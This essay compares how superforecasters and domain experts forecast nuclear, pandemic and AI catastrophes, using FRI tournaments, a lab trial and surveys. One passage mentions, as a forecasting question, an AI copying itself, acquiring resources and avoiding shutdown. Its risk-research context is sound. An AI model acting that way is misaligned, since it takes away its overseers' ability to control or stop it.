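The longer historical record also does little to show which group was more accurate. Most XPT forecasters who discussed a base rate for nuclear catastrophe put it at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave them one or two events in 77 years, and some excluded those because they happened during a world war. One team wrote that the choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Some who started from zero used the rule of three, under which n years without an event are compatible, at the 95%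 level, with a yearly risk as high as 3/n. For 77 years that is 3.9% a year, well above any group's forecast.

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Most forecasts of disaster by then were so low that we will learn very little about which group was more accurate if no disaster occurs. We could learn more from whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he has not, it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

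### Beginners in a laboratory

The clearest case of experts being too alarmed comes from outside the XPT. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no instruction beyond training in safety and in the use of language models. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

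The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

FRI had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these numbers before the results were in. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the medians:

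| | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who presumably know the work best, were the least accurate. Their forecast for beginners with models was almost eight times the actual rate, compared with about three times for the superforecasters.

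The samples are small, and none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. A t-test, which checks whether chance could easily produce a gap of the observed size, gives p-values of 0.73 (without models) and 0.24 (with models) for the superforecasters against all the experts, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest p-value is 0.065, for the virologists against everyone else on beginners with models. When FRI resampled the forecasts many times, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which is suggestive but still leaves a lot of room for luck.

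The virologists also seem to have overestimated the beginners' skill more than the AI's help. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3 (from 30% to 40%), while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists may therefore have been closer on how much AI helps in relative terms. People who have done a procedure for years can forget how hard it was to learn, and this would produce the same forecasts without any special fear of AI. The forecasts are still alarming, because more people could misuse the skill if beginners were more competent.

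The trial is also weaker evidence about AI than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but there were so few successes that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%). The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them.

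The forecasters who predicted the trial best didn't give very different estimates of the outbreak risk from the group as a whole. FRI asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median of all 77 forecasters was 0.3%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, it was 0.18%, and the two ranges of answers overlapped heavily. FRI then shared the results with the forecasters, and 65 replied. Of those, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

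### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock, one of the three people who run FRI, asked specialists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022. Nobody had identified superforecasters when he asked the questions, so the paper compares specialists with well-educated people from outside the field.

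Specialists in nuclear proliferation raised fewer false alarms than the other forecasters. This comparison comes close to testing the charge of alarm bias, because experts have career reasons to exaggerate the importance of their subject. When the specialists gave a country a better than even chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), while the others were wrong 45% of the time (37 of 83). The specialists also missed fewer of the countries that did go nuclear. Both groups overestimated proliferation on average, but the specialists did so less.

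The specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters on proliferation, but not on borders. The standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where zero is perfect. The specialists scored 0.034 on proliferation and the others scored 0.057. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is not a significant difference. Both groups tended to underestimate the probability that borders would change.

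The study was small and rough. Thirteen people took part in 1988, only four of them proliferation specialists. In 1997 there were 34 participants, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in borders. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round a 3% risk to zero. Zero made up 65% of all answers.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war. The proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others at 13%. The figures were 11% and 18% for 25 years, and 40% and 42% for a century. The XPT's nuclear specialists likewise gave lower risks than the college graduates in FRI's parallel survey, but higher ones than the superforecasters, so whether experts look alarmist depends partly on the comparison group.

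The specialists scored better than the others on nuclear war up to 2022, but because no war occurred, the lowest forecasts were bound to score best. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, taking the 10-year and 25-year forecasts together. The specialists then did worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. For catastrophes, they recommend logarithmic scoring, which penalises a forecaster by −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, so both look about equally bad. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 2.3, so the person who said 1% is penalised twice as much.

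## Whether the gap returned in later studies

FRI has compared experts and superforecasters several times since the XPT. The gap returned on nuclear war, where FRI recruited experts differently than it had for the XPT. On epidemics and AI progress, the two groups now mostly agree, although those studies asked about milder events. Another study, on AI and extinction, can't measure a typical gap because FRI chose participants who disagreed, but it is the best evidence on why people disagree.

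### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested both ideas in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree must state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

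The 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to put that chance above 10%. FRI found them through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and other people in effective altruism.

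The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics read background material on AI risk and asked specialists questions. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

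| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
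| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously since the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of the disagreement, at least among people this committed.

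The final medians differ by a factor of 167, compared with 8 for AI extinction in the XPT. The factor of 167 doesn't show how far a typical expert is from a typical superforecaster. The more useful finding is that both sides expected very capable AI this century and nearly agreed about severe harm over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

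The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed about speed. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Small differences can add up quickly in such arguments. Suppose that an AI catastrophe needs five things to go wrong in turn. Someone who gives each of them a 72.5% chance, once the earlier ones have happened, ends up at about 20%:

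0.725⁵ ≈ 0.20

Someone who gives each of them 26% ends up at 0.12%. So a difference of less than a factor of three at each step is enough to produce the whole gap. (The five steps are only an illustration. Participants had many different stories about how things might go wrong.)

The skeptics were also concerned about AI in the long run, which makes it harder to believe that the concerned group was simply gloomy about it. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the two groups nearly agreed about a broad list of harms, some much milder than extinction, and this doesn't show that the concerned group was right about this century. Being too easily persuaded by long, speculative arguments could also bias people toward alarm, if most of the arguments in circulation end in disaster. Yet people who distrust such arguments could miss an unprecedented danger, because it can only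 be identified in theory before it happens.

Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to find questions resolving by 2030 that would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That is sensible if the peers would be responding to new evidence, but it also suggests that both the sceptics and the worried are influenced by their peers' opinions on AI risk.

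Temperament may also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the skeptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience, but neither suggestion is based on a personality test.

### A wider search for nuclear experts

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a rerun of part of the XPT. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median was 5% for 110 nuclear experts, 1% for 41 superforecasters and 10% for 401 members of the American public.

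FRI and its partner, the Open Nuclear Network, advertised for experts through professional bodies such as the European Leadership Network. They also searched the staff pages and author lists of relevant organisations. They asked the people they approached to nominate two others who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. To qualify, experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 qualified and 110 completed the first survey. All but one of those 110 completed the second, whereas about half the XPT's experts had dropped out.

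In the XPT, about a dozen nuclear specialists took part, and their median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 was about twice the superforecasters'. The later study had 110 experts, mostly from universities and think tanks, and their median was five times the superforecasters'. This larger gap counts against the idea that FRI's links to effective altruism produced the difference in the XPT.

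The broader selection argument could still hold, since fear of nuclear war may draw people into the field. Experts at advocacy organisations tended to give higher figures, and those with government ties lower ones, but the groups were too small for the differences to be statistically significant. Years of experience made no significant difference. The experts and superforecasters also did not differ significantly in their views on deterrence, escalation, disarmament or the spread of weapons through nuclear energy, so there is no obvious ideological divide between them.

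The superforecasters also knew roughly what the experts thought. They predicted the experts' median probability of a catastrophe more accurately than the experts did, but still gave much lower estimates of their own.

Part of the larger ratio comes from the superforecasters, whose 2024 answers don't fit well with those in the XPT. In 2022 their median was 1.825% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 0.063% a year. In 2024 it was 1% for a war that kills 10 million people by 2045, or a little under 0.05% a year. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the 2024 figure should be higher. The two panels weren't the same people, and a difference this small could be chance. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' median as a fixed standard for measuring the experts' error.

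The medians for events before 2030 are more revealing than the headline figure:

| Event before 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear launch because of a false alarm | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 0.5% | 1% |
| A non-state group acquires nuclear weapons | 0.3% | 1% |
| A new nuclear state other than Iran | 5% | 1% |
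| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 30% | 25% |
| Over 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and the USA | 1.8% | 5% |
| Over 500 deaths in fighting between India and Pakistan | 6.5% | 20% |
| China invades Taiwan | 19% | 25% |

The experts gave higher probabilities for every kind of fighting and detonation, but lower probabilities for more countries acquiring nuclear weapons. The XPT's nuclear specialists showed the same pattern, which is hard to explain as a general tendency to expect the worst.

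Five of the experts' nine medians are between 1% and 1.3%. For the same five events, the superforecasters' medians run from 0.05% to 5%, a hundredfold range. The college graduates in FRI's 2022 survey had also answered as if 1% were the lowest answer they could give. A quarter of the nuclear experts did go lower, giving an accidental detonation a probability of 0.01% or less. But if many experts were rounding very small probabilities up to 1%, their medians for the rarest events would be too high even if none of them were alarmist.

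Nuclear experts have long given high figures. Williams and colleagues cite the Lugar Survey of 2005, in which 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security gave a median probability of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years. There was no attack. That outcome had a probability of 80% under their forecast and 98% under a forecast of 2%, so it favors the lower forecast by a factor of only 98/80, or about 1.2.

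### Epidemics and a missed date

The XPT's biology results came from seven specialists and were about the weakest evidence in the tournament. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a much better sample of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the experts had doctorates, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and some were on the faculty of leading molecular biology labs.

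FRI asked for the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

The XPT gave no reason to expect a large gap here. Its biology experts had given lower figures than the superforecasters for attacks that kill 100,000 people. Their much higher figures were for the death of a tenth of humanity or more, which the 2025 study didn't ask about. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a little more evidence that the two groups agree about less deadly events. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed its estimate of yearly deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers,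 and arrived at similar medians.

Most participants in the 2025 study didn't expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. People inclined to overstate risks would be more likely to predict a dangerous ability too early than five years too late.

If the experts had meant the 1.5% literally, the news about o3 should have raised their forecast fivefold at once. But when FRI surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters for the later Active Site trial of beginners in a laboratory, their median forecast for a very similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. Parry and colleagues report that the median fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's disappointing results for AI. The panel was new, however, and their paper doesn't give separate medians for experts and superforecasters.

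The earlier experts may have overestimated how much a good score on a written test would matter in practice, or the later forecasters may have been counting on safeguards. In the July 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safety filters hard to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

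After the trial, the forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk also moved noticeably closer together. Four months of debate in the XPT and eight weeks of adversarial collaboration had produced very little convergence. The forecasters saw each other's answers as well as the results, so the trial may not explain all of the change, but an experiment with a measured outcome does seem to resolve more disagreement than an exchange of arguments.

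### A standing panel on AI

Since June 2025 FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. The experts include computer scientists at leading universities, economists, AI company staff and people in AI policy. In the first three waves, these professions differed about as often as expected by chance. Experts and superforecasters also rarely differed much, but when they did, the experts expected faster AI progress.

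The same was true in the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Both groups may have underestimated AI progress. On a set of very hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, although on a set of only 15 problems.

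By spring 2026 the gap between the experts and the superforecasters on AI's effect on society had shrunk by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts the same people made nine months apart, using a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average forecast for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

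On some questions, the superforecasters now expect slightly faster AI progress than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

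Almost 70% of the superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. Expecting slow AI progress can therefore no longer be a superforecaster's main reason for giving a low risk estimate.

### Back to the XPT's threshold

LEAP mostly asks about AI progress, so agreement between experts and superforecasters on its questions shows little about whether they agree on extinction. In May and June 2026, it asked about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts a 62% chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

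Here are the gaps for each subject in the XPT and in the later studies:

| Study | Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity, by 2050 | 1.825% | 3.4% | 1.9 |
| Nuclear study, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million, by 2045 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| XPT, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
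| Biology study, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000, in 2028 | similar | 0.3% | about 1 |
| XPT, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI event kills 50 or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 0.9 |

In biology and AI, the gap between experts and superforecasters disappeared, but the questions' death threshold had also dropped from hundreds of millions to 100,000 or even 50. These results therefore can't show that the XPT's experts were unusual, or that experts have since become less worried. The nuclear threshold also dropped, by a factor of about 80, but the gap there grew, so severity alone doesn't explain when the two groups disagree.

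A fairer test for AI would keep the threshold where it was, and LEAP's 2026 survey did ask about catastrophe as the XPT had defined it. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figure was 10%. (For a catastrophe from any cause it was 15%.)

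The XPT's AI experts had estimated 12%, and its superforecasters 2.13%, without assuming any particular pace of progress. The estimates of a panel about ten times larger are close to the experts' figure if it assumes rapid progress, and to the superforecasters' if it assumes slow progress.

LEAP's unconditional figure should be somewhere in between, but the numbers from an early LEAP result can't be used as weights to calculate it. FRI first reported that result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The question had asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest to reality. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" might think rapid progress is very likely or very unlikely. FRI corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

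Even so, an answer between 2% and 10% would mean that the XPT's AI experts were more worried than LEAP's, as the selection argument implies. The difference would be trivial if the answer were near 10%, but if it were near 2%, recruitment could account for most of the XPT gap on AI catastrophe. FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians for these questions, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters would still give lower estimates at the same threshold.
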